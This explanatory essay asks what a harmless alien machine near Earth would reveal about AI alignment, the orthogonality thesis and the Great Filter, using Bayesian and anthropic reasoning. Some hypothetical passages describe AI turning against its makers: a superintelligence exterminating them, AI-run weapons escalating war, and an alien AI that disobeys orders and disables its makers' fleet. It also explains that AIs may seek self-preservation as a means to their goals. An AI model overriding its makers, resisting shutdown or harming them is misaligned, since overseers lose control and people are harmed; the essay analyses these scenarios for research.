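# What Confirmed Alien Machine Intelligence Would Tell Us about AI Alignment and the Great Filter

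## The three claims that an alien machine could test

Confirmed alien machine intelligence would bear on both the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) and the search for life beyond Earth. An alien machine is an artificial system built by a civilization that did not arise on Earth, or a later system descended from such a system. If people confirmed that a working alien machine was near Earth and had harmed no one, what should they conclude about AI?

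Finding an advanced alien AI that does us no harm would not be enough to show that advanced AI is safer than many researchers fear. How the machine treats strangers is a separate question from how it treated the beings who built it, and from how often civilizations survive building such a machine. Distinguishing these questions requires some terms from AI alignment and from research on the Great Filter.

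### What governments have confirmed so far

As of late November 2026, the United States government, which runs a large public programme on the question, has not confirmed any alien machine. On 20 November 2026, the Department of War published its eighth batch of files on unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP, the official successor to "UFO"), as David reported in *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* (2026). The department describes the files in this collection as unresolved cases, meaning that the government cannot say definitively what the observers or instruments detected, sometimes for lack of data.

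The *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* (UAP) gives the latest annual figures from the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), the Pentagon office that investigates UAP reports. It covers data up to 30 May 2025, though AARO released it only in July 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). AARO received 319 reports in the period and resolved 114 of them, all as ordinary things: balloons, birds, satellites, aircraft, drones, one rocket launch and one man in a jet pack. It archived another 191 because they had too little data to judge. It also found no evidence that the government or any private body had ever captured material from a UAP.

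The annual report does not mention extraterrestrials. The plainest official statement came earlier, at a Department of Defense briefing in March 2024, when AARO's acting director, Tim Phillips, said the office had found "no verifiable evidence that any UAP sighting has represented extraterrestrial activity". *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files* (Brown, 2026) reported in August 2026 that this was still the office's position.

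### The Great Filter

The Great Filter is whatever makes dead matter so unlikely to give rise to a civilization that visibly spreads among the stars. The economist Robin Hanson coined the term in *The Great Filter* (1998), and his argument starts from how life behaves on Earth. Living things and human societies move into every niche they can reach, and a few willing colonists are enough, even if everybody else prefers to stay home. Given the technology, then, some descendants of a civilization like ours should settle other planets, then other stars and eventually other galaxies, and a million years is a short time on that scale. They would also leave marks astronomers could see, for instance by turning asteroids into solar collectors or enclosing whole stars.

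Astronomers see nothing of the kind. Stars and galaxies look just as physics would lead one to expect if nobody had touched them. Hanson therefore laid out a path from dead matter to visible expansion and asked where it breaks:

1. the right star system, with organic chemicals
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
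6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. the stage humanity has reached
9. an explosion of colonization

Hanson did not intend the list to be complete. The chances of passing each step multiply, so if there are N stars and step i lets through a fraction pᵢ of the cases that reach it, the expected number of expanding civilizations is N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. Hanson put N at about a billion trillion (10²¹), and we see no expanding civilizations, so the product of the fractions cannot be much more than one in 10²¹. To show that this number is not absurd, he used a revised list of eleven steps, with about nine hard biological ones plus getting the right planet and surviving the near future. If each step lets through one case in a hundred, the product is 10⁻²², which is small enough.

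At least one step on the path to an expanding civilization is much harder than it looks. If that step lies before humanity's present stage, the filter is early and we have already been extraordinarily lucky. A late filter lies after that stage, so almost every civilization that gets as far as we have then fails to expand. Hanson regarded signs of extraterrestrials as probably bad news because the easier it is to reach our stage, the more of the difficulty must lie ahead. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020) adds that, on this argument, the news gets worse the closer the discovered life is to human development. The paper makes an exception for civilizations that have passed the filter, because finding that planets with lasting, large-scale technology are common would suggest that the hardest step is behind us.

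Hanson guessed that most of the filter lies in biology. Lane (2025) disagrees. *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, a philosophical defence of taking alien visitation seriously, argues that recent work on the origin of life has left no good candidate for an early filter. Hanson used an example about picking locks to show why checking the fossil record for the steps that took longest cannot settle the question.

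Suppose someone has one hour to open five locks in order, by trial and error. The locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so nearly every attempt runs out of time. In the rare attempts that succeed, the first two locks take about as long as usual (0.0096 and 0.075 hours on average) and the third takes 0.20 hours. The last two take 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times as hard as the other. People looking back over Earth's history are in the same position as someone who has opened all five locks. They can't work out from the timing of the hard steps which one was hardest, but evidence from elsewhere might help them do so.

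That evidence could well be a machine. A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that flies to another star, gathers local material and builds copies of itself, which then fly on. Hanson thought that probes weighing less than a kilogram and carrying machine intelligence might be possible within a few centuries. Such probes could become very numerous. If every probe builds two working copies, the thirty-eighth generation alone numbers about 275 billion, and the galaxy has some hundreds of billions of stars. Many probes would fail or arrive where another had already been, but a few more generations would make up for many of these losses. A probe needs no crew, and its makers may have died out long before it arrives.

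### Goals, means and alignment

An AI is aligned if it pursues what its makers want or would endorse, and misaligned if its goals conflict with theirs. Its makers are the beings, biological or otherwise, who first built its line of machines. Much of the worry about misaligned AI rests on the distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues only as a means to other goals.

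Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with different final goals tend to seek the same means. A machine built to find prime numbers and one built to look after coral reefs have unrelated purposes, but both need energy, and neither can do its job once somebody has switched it off. Lane argues that we can know nothing about an alien civilization's ultimate goals, but we can expect it to want self-preservation and resources, because those help with nearly any goal, including unselfish ones.

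Value convergence is the bolder claim that advanced agents of different origin come to hold similar *final* values. If it is true, the prime-finder and the reef-keeper would end up caring about the same things, given enough intelligence and enough time to reflect. One can easily accept instrumental convergence and reject value convergence, because agents with different final values may still want the same means, as two armies may both want the same bridge.

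The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, a brilliant mind could pursue a goal that people would find pointless or horrible without making any mistake in its reasoning. The thesis has stronger and weaker versions, some much easier to test than others.

### Three claims, and how they come apart

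Three propositions are at stake in the case of the harmless alien machine:

- **Orthogonality:** intelligence and final goals can vary independently.
- **Value convergence:** advanced agents come to share final values.
- **AI ruin:** misaligned AI commonly ends the civilizations that build it.

People tend to combine these claims into arguments in which no step follows from the one before. A pessimist may argue that a clever machine can have any goal, so it will probably have the wrong one, so civilizations that build such a machine die, which is why we see no others. An optimist may answer that intelligence brings wisdom and wisdom brings kindness, so there was never much to fear.

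The pessimist's first step is orthogonality. This is a claim about which minds are possible, and it leaves open how hard it is to build the one you want. Orthogonality could be true even if engineers found it routine to give a machine the goals they intend. It even helps them, since it implies that a highly intelligent machine with their goals is possible. If orthogonality were false, and high intelligence forced every mind toward some fixed set of goals, engineers who wanted other goals could not build a highly intelligent machine that had them.

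The optimist has a similar problem. The claim that advanced agents converge on the same values leaves open what those values are. The agents might all want to maximize computation, without caring about whoever already lived on the planets they used. Hanson's evolutionary argument suggests one way this could happen. He observes that organisms have always been free to pursue any purpose, but those whose purposes lead to the most reproduction end up dominating the future. If probes copied themselves with small variations for a million years, the survivors might well pursue similar goals, because selection would have removed the lines that cared about anything that slowed them down. Their values would have converged, but the result would be terrible for anyone living in the next system they reached.

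Orthogonality and convergence do not strictly exclude each other, though people often treat them as rivals. A superintelligent prime-finder could be possible even if the processes that produce advanced minds almost never result in one.

The pessimist's last step, from ruined civilizations to an empty sky, fails because, as Lane briefly argues, an AI that drove its makers to extinction would take their place. It would be capable and have a use for resources, so it could still spread in ways astronomers could see. Misaligned AI could therefore be the normal fate of civilizations without explaining why we see no expansion. For AI to be the filter, the machines must usually destroy their makers and then fail to spread visibly, and the second condition needs its own explanation. Conversely, the filter could be late and have nothing to do with AI if nuclear war or ecological collapse, two of the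 dangers Hanson considered, destroys nearly every civilization first.

### Aligned with its makers, kind to strangers

Alignment is a relation between a machine and its makers, and humans would be strangers to a visiting alien machine. The machine could be aligned with its makers and still harm humans, or be misaligned and treat humans well.

A civilization that wants security and living space above everything might build an AI to get them. If that AI came to the solar system and took apart the inner planets, including Earth, for building material, it would kill humanity while doing exactly what its makers hoped for. By any reasonable standard, the makers would have solved their alignment problem.

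Suppose aliens built an AI to wipe out possible rivals on other worlds, but something went wrong in the work and the machine came to care about living things wherever it found them. It refused its orders, disabled its makers' fleet and has looked after young civilizations ever since. The machine was a catastrophic alignment failure for its makers, even though it would seem saintly to humans.

A harmless machine near Earth is direct evidence of how that machine has treated strangers so far. Its implications for alignment depend on facts that nobody could see from its behaviour here, especially what its makers wanted and what happened to them. Calling the machine "kind" goes further than the evidence, because the word describes a motive. A more neutral term is "restraint", meaning that a capable machine does not take resources or interfere where it could.

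### Why an alien case would be worth having

Although the inferences are this loose, the case is worth studying because the existing sample is so limited. Humans built every AI that researchers have studied so far, and the leading language models learned from text and images that humans produced. Even that human record is less varied than it looks. Lane cites an argument that most human civilizations never collapsed but were absorbed into a single "Central Civilization" that now includes nearly all of humanity.

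This makes it hard to draw general conclusions from the AI systems on Earth. If models from several companies express similar values, that could be because intelligence tends toward those values, or because the models learned from much the same writing and their developers corrected them with similar aims. Studying more models of the same kind will not show which explanation is right. A machine from another origin would have had different makers and a different history. Lane argues that complex technologies from separately evolved civilizations should differ far more than the Viking longship and the Polynesian catamaran, which look quite unlike each other even though one species built both for travel on water.

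An alien machine could also be useful because of its age. Lane cites an estimate that the median potentially habitable planet in the galaxy is about two billion years older than Earth, and he infers that any civilization we met would be substantially older than ours. Its machines might have been running for longer than humans have existed. We currently have no data on whether an AI's goals remain stable over thousands or millions of years, and no laboratory experiment can run that long. One alien machine would provide some data, but it would be a single case, and humans would have had no control over how it was selected.

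## How one observation changes the odds, and how selection distorts it

Suppose somebody confirms that there is an alien machine near Earth and that it has left the planet alone. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, determines how much this one case should change our opinion of alien machines in general. The calculation is short, but the probabilities that go into it are hard to choose because anyone able to do the calculation lives on a world that no visitor has destroyed.

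### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. If there are only two rival hypotheses, the odds on one of them are its probability divided by the probability of the other, so a hypothesis with a probability of 0.2 has odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Then:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A ratio of 8 multiplies the odds by 8, a ratio of one half halves them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Even a striking observation is therefore uninformative when every rival hypothesis predicts it equally well. For example, finding that the machine could repair itself would hardly help anyone decide whether such machines are dangerous, because any machine that still works after traveling between stars can probably repair itself,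 whether or not it is dangerous.

In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, Vinding applies the rule to the case where nobody has seen anything truly unusual. He assumes a 10% chance that some civilization could have reached us by now and a 10% chance that it would then be here, which gives a 1% starting probability that advanced aliens are around Earth. He puts the chance that they would leave no trace if they are here at 10%, and the chance that we would see nothing truly unusual if they are not at 98%. The likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.98, or about a tenth, so the probability drops from 1% to about 0.1%.

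Vinding calls these numbers loose guesses, and the result depends heavily on the 10% for perfect hiding. Someone who thought visitors would hide perfectly 98% of the time would get a ratio of 1, so for them an empty sky would be no evidence against visitors.

### A machine that spares a living world

For a machine in plain view, we compare two hypotheses about how such machines behave. Under hypothesis A, 80% of the machines that visit a living world spare it. Under hypothesis N, only 10% do. For simplicity, we assume that one of the two is true and give A a prior probability (its probability before the observation) of 0.2. These figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning, and nobody has measured anything like them.

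A machine visiting Earth and sparing it is eight times as probable under A as under N. Observing this multiplies the odds on A by eight, from 1:4 to 2:1. A pessimist who gave A a probability of 0.2 would now give it 0.67 and be mildly optimistic. A firmer pessimist who started at 0.01 would only reach about 0.07, so two people can agree about the strength of the evidence and still disagree about the conclusion.

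Even if A is true, it describes only the machines' restraint, and leaves their alignment and their motives open.

### Worlds with nobody left to report

The ratio of 8 would be right for an astronomer who chose a living world in advance and then watched what a machine did there. People on Earth are in a different position because they would not be alive to compare hypotheses if a visitor had sterilized the planet.

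*Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom, 2002) introduces this kind of problem with a fishing net. If you catch a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, that is no evidence that the pond lacks smaller fish if smaller fish slip through your net. The net causes an ordinary selection effect. An observation selection effect is the special case in which the data are filtered by the need for someone to exist to observe them.

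To put this into the example, let v be the share of inhabited worlds that machines visit. Visitors destroy 20% of the worlds they reach if A is true and 90% if N is true. Now treat Earth as a random pick from all the worlds that survive, visited or not. Under A, the share of survivors with a restrained machine nearby is 0.8v/(0.8v + 1 − v). Under N it is 0.1v/(0.1v + 1 − v). Dividing one by the other gives the corrected ratio:

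likelihood ratio = [0.8/(0.8v + 1 − v)] ÷ [0.1/(0.1v + 1 − v)]

It is easier to see what this does by counting worlds. The table starts with 1,000 inhabited worlds each time.

| Share visited (v) | Survivors if A is true | Survivors if N is true | Likelihood ratio | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 998, of which 8 visited | 991, of which 1 visited | 7.9 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 900, of which 400 visited | 550, of which 50 visited | 4.9 | 0.55 |
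| 0.99 | 802, of which 792 visited | 109, of which 99 visited | 1.09 | 0.21 |

When visits are rare, hardly any worlds are destroyed under either hypothesis, so the correction is too small to matter. When machines visit half of all worlds, a random survivor has a 44% chance of having a restrained visitor under A and a 9% chance under N, so seeing one is still good evidence for A. When machines visit nearly every world, 99% of survivors have a restrained visitor under A and 91% do under N. The destroyed worlds would have distinguished the two hypotheses, but they have no observers left to include in the comparison. If machines visited every world (v = 1), all survivors would have a restrained visitor under both hypotheses, and the ratio would be 1.

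Restraint is therefore the weakest evidence where visits are most common. Nobody knows v, and finding a machine nearby is itself a reason to think that visits are common. Suppose that, under either hypothesis, v is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.99. The ratio is then about 1.09 and A ends at 0.21, nearly the same as if you had known that v was 0.99. In a galaxy where visits are rare, people on a random surviving world would almost never have seen a machine, so nearly all the probability of seeing one comes from the case where visits are common and restraint is uninformative.

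More data of the same sort would not necessarily help. Bostrom imagines that we could ask every intelligent species in the cosmos, by telepathy, whether intelligent life evolved on their planet. They would all say yes, so we would learn nothing about how easily it evolves. We would likewise learn nothing by asking every surviving world in a heavily visited galaxy whether its visitors had been restrained. But Bostrom adds that the survey would be informative if we knew both how many aliens replied and how many planets there were to begin with. If 802 of a known 1,000 worlds answered, the obvious conclusion would be A, and if 109 answered, it would be N.

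The correction also assumes that surviving worlds have about the same number of observers, and that a destructive machine strikes before anyone exists to notice it. If such machines usually arrived after observers had appeared and took centuries to destroy them, many observers would see a destructive machine. Finding a restrained one would then be much stronger evidence.

### Two assumptions about being an observer

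Treating Earth as a random survivor was a choice. It follows what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, meaning those you ought to count yourself among. The assumption is a rule for setting probabilities, and using it doesn't require believing that we were really placed here at random.

Bostrom argues that science needs some such rule. If the universe is large enough, every possible observation gets made somewhere, if only by a brain formed in a random fluctuation. The radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. A theory that put it at 3.1 would still imply that a few deluded observers somewhere measure 2.7. Both theories therefore make it certain that somebody measures 2.7, so that fact alone can't decide between them. Self-sampling lets the measurement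 count against the 3.1 theory, because under that theory a random observer would almost certainly measure 3.1.

Under the self-indication assumption, your own existence also counts as evidence for a hypothesis, in proportion to the number of observers it implies. When v is 0.5, A leaves 900 surviving worlds and N leaves 550, so finding ourselves alive multiplies the odds on A by 900/550, or about 1.64. Seeing the restrained machine then multiplies them by 4.89, for a combined factor of 8, the same ratio we had before accounting for selection. This happens at every value of v because the number of survivors under each hypothesis appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator and cancels, leaving the ratio of worlds with a restrained visitor, 400 to 50.

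At v = 0.99 the final probability of A is again 0.67, but almost all of the increase comes from our existence, which multiplies the odds by 7.4, while detecting the machine multiplies them by only 1.09. Someone who accepts self-indication and somehow knew that machines visit nearly every world would raise the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.65 before anyone had detected a machine, only because A leaves more people alive.

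Many philosophers find that sort of inference hard to accept. Bostrom illustrates the objection with a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, one implying a trillion trillion observers in the cosmos and the other a trillion times as many. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them, but the philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times as likely to be true. If one theory implied an infinite universe, the self-indication assumption would make us certain of it without any experiment. Bostrom rejects the assumption for these reasons.

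Defenders of self-indication can point out that it blocks the doomsday argument. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, that the two totals seem equally likely, and that you are roughly the 60 billionth person. By self-sampling alone, that position is a thousand times as probable if the total is the smaller one, so you should be 99.9% sure that humanity will end comparatively soon, without having examined any actual danger. Self-indication favours the larger total by the same factor of a thousand, which cancels this shift exactly. Bostrom grants the cancellation, but thinks there are other ways to resist the argument.

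The dispute is still open. Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, applied three rival principles to the Great Filter and described them as contentious, with at most one correct. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, lists self-indication as a consideration that would favour the existence of advanced beings elsewhere, but notes that other theories reject it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Olson and Ord used self-indication to model alien civilizations, Hanson and his co-authors implicitly used self-sampling, and Finnveden used an approach based on decision theory.

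An argument about volcanoes and asteroids also leads to the full ratio of 8, without relying on self-indication. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record leads us to underestimate any kind of catastrophe that would leave no observers. In their example, each period of history has an even chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity survives an eruption only one time in ten. Among the periods that people live through, 1 in 11 contains an eruption, so a survivor who estimates the rate from the record seems to get a figure 5.5 times too low.

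Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the 1 in 11 figure but denies that it misleads anyone. Given that we have survived, the observed frequency of eruptions suggests a higher true rate. But our long survival is also strong evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a reliable guide, and people who worry about it have considered only the first effect.

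The same two steps work for machines. When v is 0.5, Earth had a 90% chance of surviving if A is true and a 55% chance if N is true, so its survival favours A by a factor of 1.64. The corrected ratio of 4.9 covers only what we learn after taking survival for granted. Multiplying the two gives 8 again. The numbers match those of self-indication, but the reasoning is different because we use the chance that a particular planet survives, without considering whether a crowded universe is more probable than an empty one.

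In an example from Thomas, David finds ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is worthless as evidence for the diet, because he looked only for people who had already reached a hundred. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had reached a hundred, he would have learned a good deal. The issue is whether Earth is like the centenarians David sought out or like people picked at random when they were young.

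The answer depends on how we describe the evidence. If the evidence is that Earth has survived, it counts in favor of A, which made Earth's survival more probable. If the evidence is only that we find ourselves on some surviving planet, both hypotheses guarantee it, provided that at least a few worlds survive on each. Bostrom defends the second description for the similar question of how easily intelligent life evolves, and acknowledges that other philosophers prefer the first. Thomas supports the first with an imaginary observer on Mars, who is in no danger and could have watched life on Earth end. She could clearly apply the full ratio. A person on Earth who knows the same facts about Earth's history seems to have the same evidence, and the fact that he could not have lived to see a worse outcome doesn't weaken it.

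Thomas's argument is strong, but it has not ended the disagreement, and studying the machine more closely would not end it either. If visits are nearly universal, two careful people can agree on every fact about the same harmless machine and still reach probabilities of 0.21 and 0.67.

### The bias towards old survivors

Selection acts on machines as well as worlds, favoring the machines that last longest. A machine that lasts a billion years is far more likely to be running while humans have telescopes than one that breaks down after a century. Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, compare this to an old forest, where trees that live for more than a thousand years might be 1% of all the trees that ever grow but 10% of those standing when you visit.

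Their model covers any intelligence that produces detectable signs of technology, artificial intelligences included. They assume that its risk of coming to an end is the same every year, as with a radioactive atom. Lifetimes L then follow an exponential distribution with some average τ:

p(L) = (1/τ) e^(−L/τ)

Most lifetimes on this curve are short and a few are very long. Kipping and his co-authors next assume that the chance of our detecting an intelligence is proportional to how long it lasts. Multiplying the curve by L and rescaling gives the lifetimes of the intelligences we would detect:

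p(L | detected) = (L/τ²) e^(−L/τ)

The average of this second curve is 2τ, twice that of the first. We would find an intelligence at a random moment in its life, so its average age at discovery would be τ. If long-lived intelligences were no more likely to be found, it would be τ/2.

Nobody knows τ, and the only data point is humanity, which has lasted at least until now. Kipping and colleagues combine that fact with a deliberately vague prior for τ, cut off at some maximum. They find that first contact will more likely than not be with something older than us if the maximum is at least 2.68 times our own age. If we date ourselves from the first radio transmissions, about a century ago, the prior only has to allow that the average technological intelligence might last some 270 years. With a higher maximum, chosen to put humanity in the middle of the age ranking, the oldest 1% account for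 4% of first contacts. Kipping and colleagues call this skew "contact inequality". The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.57 for ages at contact.

The exponential curve is a simplification, as they acknowledge. It fits the lifespans of families of organisms in the fossil record fairly well, but civilizations might become safer with age, or more dangerous to themselves. The result would reverse if older intelligences were so good at hiding that a longer life made detection less likely overall. *SETI in 2020* (2021), a review of that year's work on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, judged that the argument was rigorous and that the expectation of an older species was robust even if most species are short-lived.

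Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, found a much larger bias by simulation. A technosignature is any sign of technology detectable from a distance. Light crosses the galaxy in about 100,000 years, so we can't see a technosignature that ended much longer ago than that, or one so recent that its light hasn't reached us yet. They generated a million random technosignatures within 1,000 light years of Earth, with starting times spread over the history of the galaxy and durations of up to a billion years. They gave each order of magnitude of duration the same probability, so one was as likely to last between 100 and 1,000 years as between 100 million and a billion. Then they kept only those whose light would be reaching us now.

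Nearly all the survivors of this test were very old. The minimum duration compatible with detection was around a million years, and in the version with realistic dates for the formation of habitable planets, the median age was more than 100 million years. Balbi and Ćirković also asked how many signatures the region must have produced over the galaxy's history for us to expect one today. If starting times are spread evenly, the number is the age of the galaxy, about 10 billion years, divided by how long each signature lasts. That makes 10 million signatures if each lasts a thousand years, 10,000 if each lasts a million, and 10 if each lasts a billion. The region has about 10 million star systems, so signatures lasting a thousand years would have to have appeared at practically every star.

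An old signature need not come from long-lived makers. Balbi and Ćirković point out that even the Voyager probes could survive for millions of years or longer, whether or not humanity does.

In 2021, Balbi and a colleague overstated their conclusion by describing it as independent of the true distribution of technosignatures. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) show in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* that it depends on how quickly the number of technosignatures falls with duration. They assume that the number with duration L falls off as L^(−α), for durations from one year to a billion years. If new signatures appear at a steady rate, the chance of detecting one is again proportional to L, so the number we would detect falls off as L^(1−α). If α is 1, as in the earlier simulation, the longest durations dominate completely. If α is 3, long durations are so rare that there is a 95% chance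 the signal we detect will last less than 20 years in total. The shift from mostly long to mostly short durations comes at around α = 2.

Balbi and Grimaldi think a steep curve is plausible for anything that has to be kept running, because each further year takes energy and maintenance. They explicitly leave out passive relics, which need no upkeep. A machine that spent most of its time dormant would presumably fall between these cases.

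Brightness can also outweigh age in determining which civilization we detect first. In *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, Kipping (2025) notes that fewer than 1% of stars are evolved giants, but they make up about a third of the stars visible to the naked eye because they can be seen from so far away. He suspects that the first civilization we detect will likewise be unusually loud, and perhaps in a brief or even final phase. A source that is 100 times as bright can be seen from 10 times as far away, within a volume 1,000 times as large. In Kipping's simple model, civilizations that are loud for only a millionth of the time still dominate first detections if they are more than 10,000 times as bright as the quiet ones. A civilization with a 10,000-year history would have to release 1% of its lifetime's energy in about four days. Kipping gives global nuclear war as an example of the brightest thing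 humanity could do.

Our chance of finding a machine that is already in the solar system depends less on its brightness than on how long it stays. If machines arrive at random times, one that stays for a billion years is a million times as likely to be here now as one that leaves or fails after a thousand. The machines we might meet could therefore be very unlike those that civilizations typically build. Suppose that one machine line in a thousand runs for a million years, and the other 999 run for a thousand years each. If the long-lived lines were restrained and all the others destructive, about half of the lines running at any given moment would be restrained, even though only one in a thousand lines ever built was. The makers whose machines failed early would also be missing from the sample.

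## What the empty sky already says about AI as a filter

Astronomers have searched for signs of alien technology for about sixty years and have found none. Some people think this silence hints that AI destroys the civilizations that build it. Others argue from the same silence that AI can't be what stops civilizations. The two sides disagree about what an AI does after its makers are dead.

### Garrett's case

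The astronomer Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, assumes that other technical civilizations arise in the Milky Way and that each soon develops AI and then superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than its makers. He describes two ways this could end badly. Before superintelligence arrives, rival groups could hand their weapons and defences over to AI systems that react faster than anyone intended, escalating a conflict into something like a global nuclear war that destroys both the civilization and its machines. Later, a superintelligence could decide that maintaining biological beings wastes energy and space and eliminate them, perhaps with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save anyone, because he can't see what a superintelligence would gain from a slow and fragile body.

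Living on several planets would help a civilization survive AI. If AI destroyed one settlement, the others could learn from the disaster, and a distant outpost would be a safer place to test dangerous systems. But Garrett thinks AI develops too quickly for civilizations to spread out in time. AI is mostly a computing problem and improves quickly, while space travel is limited by energy, materials and the frailty of bodies. Superintelligence might arrive within a few decades, and a self-sustaining settlement away from Earth could take many decades or even centuries. If the same order holds everywhere, nearly every civilization faces the danger while it still has only one planet. Garrett estimates that such a civilization can communicate for 100 to 200 years.

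He then puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation, which estimates how many communicating civilizations the galaxy holds at any one time:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × ft × L

The first three factors are the rate of star formation, the share of stars with planets and the number of suitable planets per system. Astronomers know these fairly well, and their product is about 0.1. The next three are the chances that life, intelligence and advanced technology appear, for which Garrett uses an optimistic combined figure of 0.1. That leaves N ≈ 0.01 × L, or one or two civilizations in the galaxy. Large radio telescopes cover only a small patch of sky at a time, so their failure to detect any civilizations would not be surprising.

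This agreement with the searches is weak evidence for an AI filter. Garrett acknowledges that biologists often put the chances of life and intelligence many orders of magnitude lower. If their combined probability were one in a million and the average lifetime were a million years, N would be 0.1, and radio telescopes would detect no signals even if no AI had ever harmed anyone.

Garrett's optimistic figures also imply that the galaxy has already produced about 100 million civilizations, if they appear at a rate of 0.01 a year and that rate has held for 10 billion years. A search for signals would miss them all because their radios stopped transmitting long ago, but the absence of their machines is harder to explain.

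### A dead civilization's machines can still expand

Lane's brief objection that a murderous AI would take its makers' place has a longer history. Katja Grace put it into the title of a blog post in November 2010, *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*. (The light cone, here, is all the space that something setting out now could ever reach.) Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A civilization builds an AI, and the AI destroys it.
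2. The AI is still there, it is at least as capable as its makers were, and more energy and matter would help it with almost any goal.
3. It therefore spreads, and astronomers elsewhere can see the results.
4. The path from dead matter to visible expansion is complete, although the makers did not live to see the end of it, so the AI was not the Great Filter.

Hanson made the same point in passing. While arguing that people should expect a substantial chance of some future disaster that prevents us from making visible use of space, he added that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis built his essay *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) on that remark. He adds that a hostile AI from elsewhere might also have reached Earth and used it for raw material, so our existence is also evidence against such AIs.

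Lewis points out an often-missed trade-off. The more confident you are that the filter lies ahead of us, the less you should expect an expanding AI to destroy us, because a late filter means that many civilizations reached our stage and none left a visible machine. If you are confident that AI is the main danger, you should think that most of the filter is behind us, since otherwise the sky would be full of other civilizations' AIs.

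There is an argument for putting the filter ahead of us. In *Beware Future Filters*, published on his blog Overcoming Bias in November 2010, Hanson credited Grace with showing that the self-indication assumption, given a Great Filter, implies doom. The assumption favours a late filter because far more observers reach our stage if the hard part comes afterwards. Hanson had welcomed self-indication because it blocks the doomsday argument, but now found that it drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity. He also calculated that having even a small part of the filter ahead would be alarming. If the whole filter is a factor of 10²¹, a tenth of it on a logarithmic scale is 10²·¹, or about 126, which would leave us with less than a 1% chance of starting a visible wave of colonization.

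None of this extra risk can be attributed to an AI that spreads. Kenzi Amodei drew that conclusion in *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Amodei argued that a rogue AI colonizing the universe would be just as visible as its makers doing the same, so the filter should make people worry less about AI and more about whatever might strike before it, including dangers nobody has thought of yet.

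Armstrong (2014) argues in *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* that either the filter is behind us or AI is hard to build. He reasons that colonizing the universe is easy for a civilization that has AI, so the filter must come before AI. If AI is also easy to build, humanity is already close to it, which leaves little room for a filter between us and AI. AI has advanced a lot since 2014, which makes the second option harder to defend. It is still open, though, because the AI in his argument has to run mines, factories and launches without any help, and nobody has built one that can.

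The objection assumes that spreading is feasible. Several readers of Armstrong's post disputed this, and one thought it vanishingly unlikely that anything self-replicating could survive a trip between stars. If that is right, distance is the filter and no theory about AI is needed. Armstrong's side can reply that there has been a great deal of time to succeed. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a new paper in which Kipping finds that an old estimate still looks viable. On that estimate, self-replicating machines could fill the galaxy within 650,000 years, less than a ten-thousandth of its age. Kipping then asks why such machines have not also spread to other galaxies, perhaps all of them.

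### How much silence rules out

A simple calculation shows how strong the objection is. Suppose N civilizations built advanced AI near enough and long enough ago for us to see the results, and each had the same independent chance e of producing a machine that expands visibly. The probability that we see nothing is then (1 − e)^N.

| Chance that each AI expands visibly (e) | Silence if 10 civilizations built AI | Silence if 1,000 did |
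|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 37% |
| 0.003 | 97% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 35% | practically 0 |

As a rule of thumb, silence has a probability of about 5% when e × N is 3. With 1,000 civilizations, silence is surprising unless at least 997 out of every 1,000 AIs fail to expand in a way we could see. With the 100 million civilizations that Garrett's optimistic figures imply, e would have to be below about 3 in 100 million. His war scenario gives a reason why the machines would die too, but his superintelligence scenario does not. He observes that a civilization of machines would be especially well suited to spread through the galaxy, and treats the absence of such civilizations as further support for a filter that acts within a few centuries. But if a superintelligence has just killed its makers, he needs to explain why no machine civilization follows.

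The same formula can't be used to determine whether e or N is small. To illustrate Lewis's trade-off with numbers, suppose the galaxy is equally likely to have 1,000 such civilizations in view or none, and, independently, that AIs are equally likely to expand usually (e = 0.5) or hardly ever (e = 0.0001). Silence rules out the combination of many civilizations and expansive AIs, and barely changes the relative odds of the other three. The probability that no such civilizations are in view rises from 0.5 to 0.69, and the probability that AIs usually expand falls from 0.5 to 0.34.

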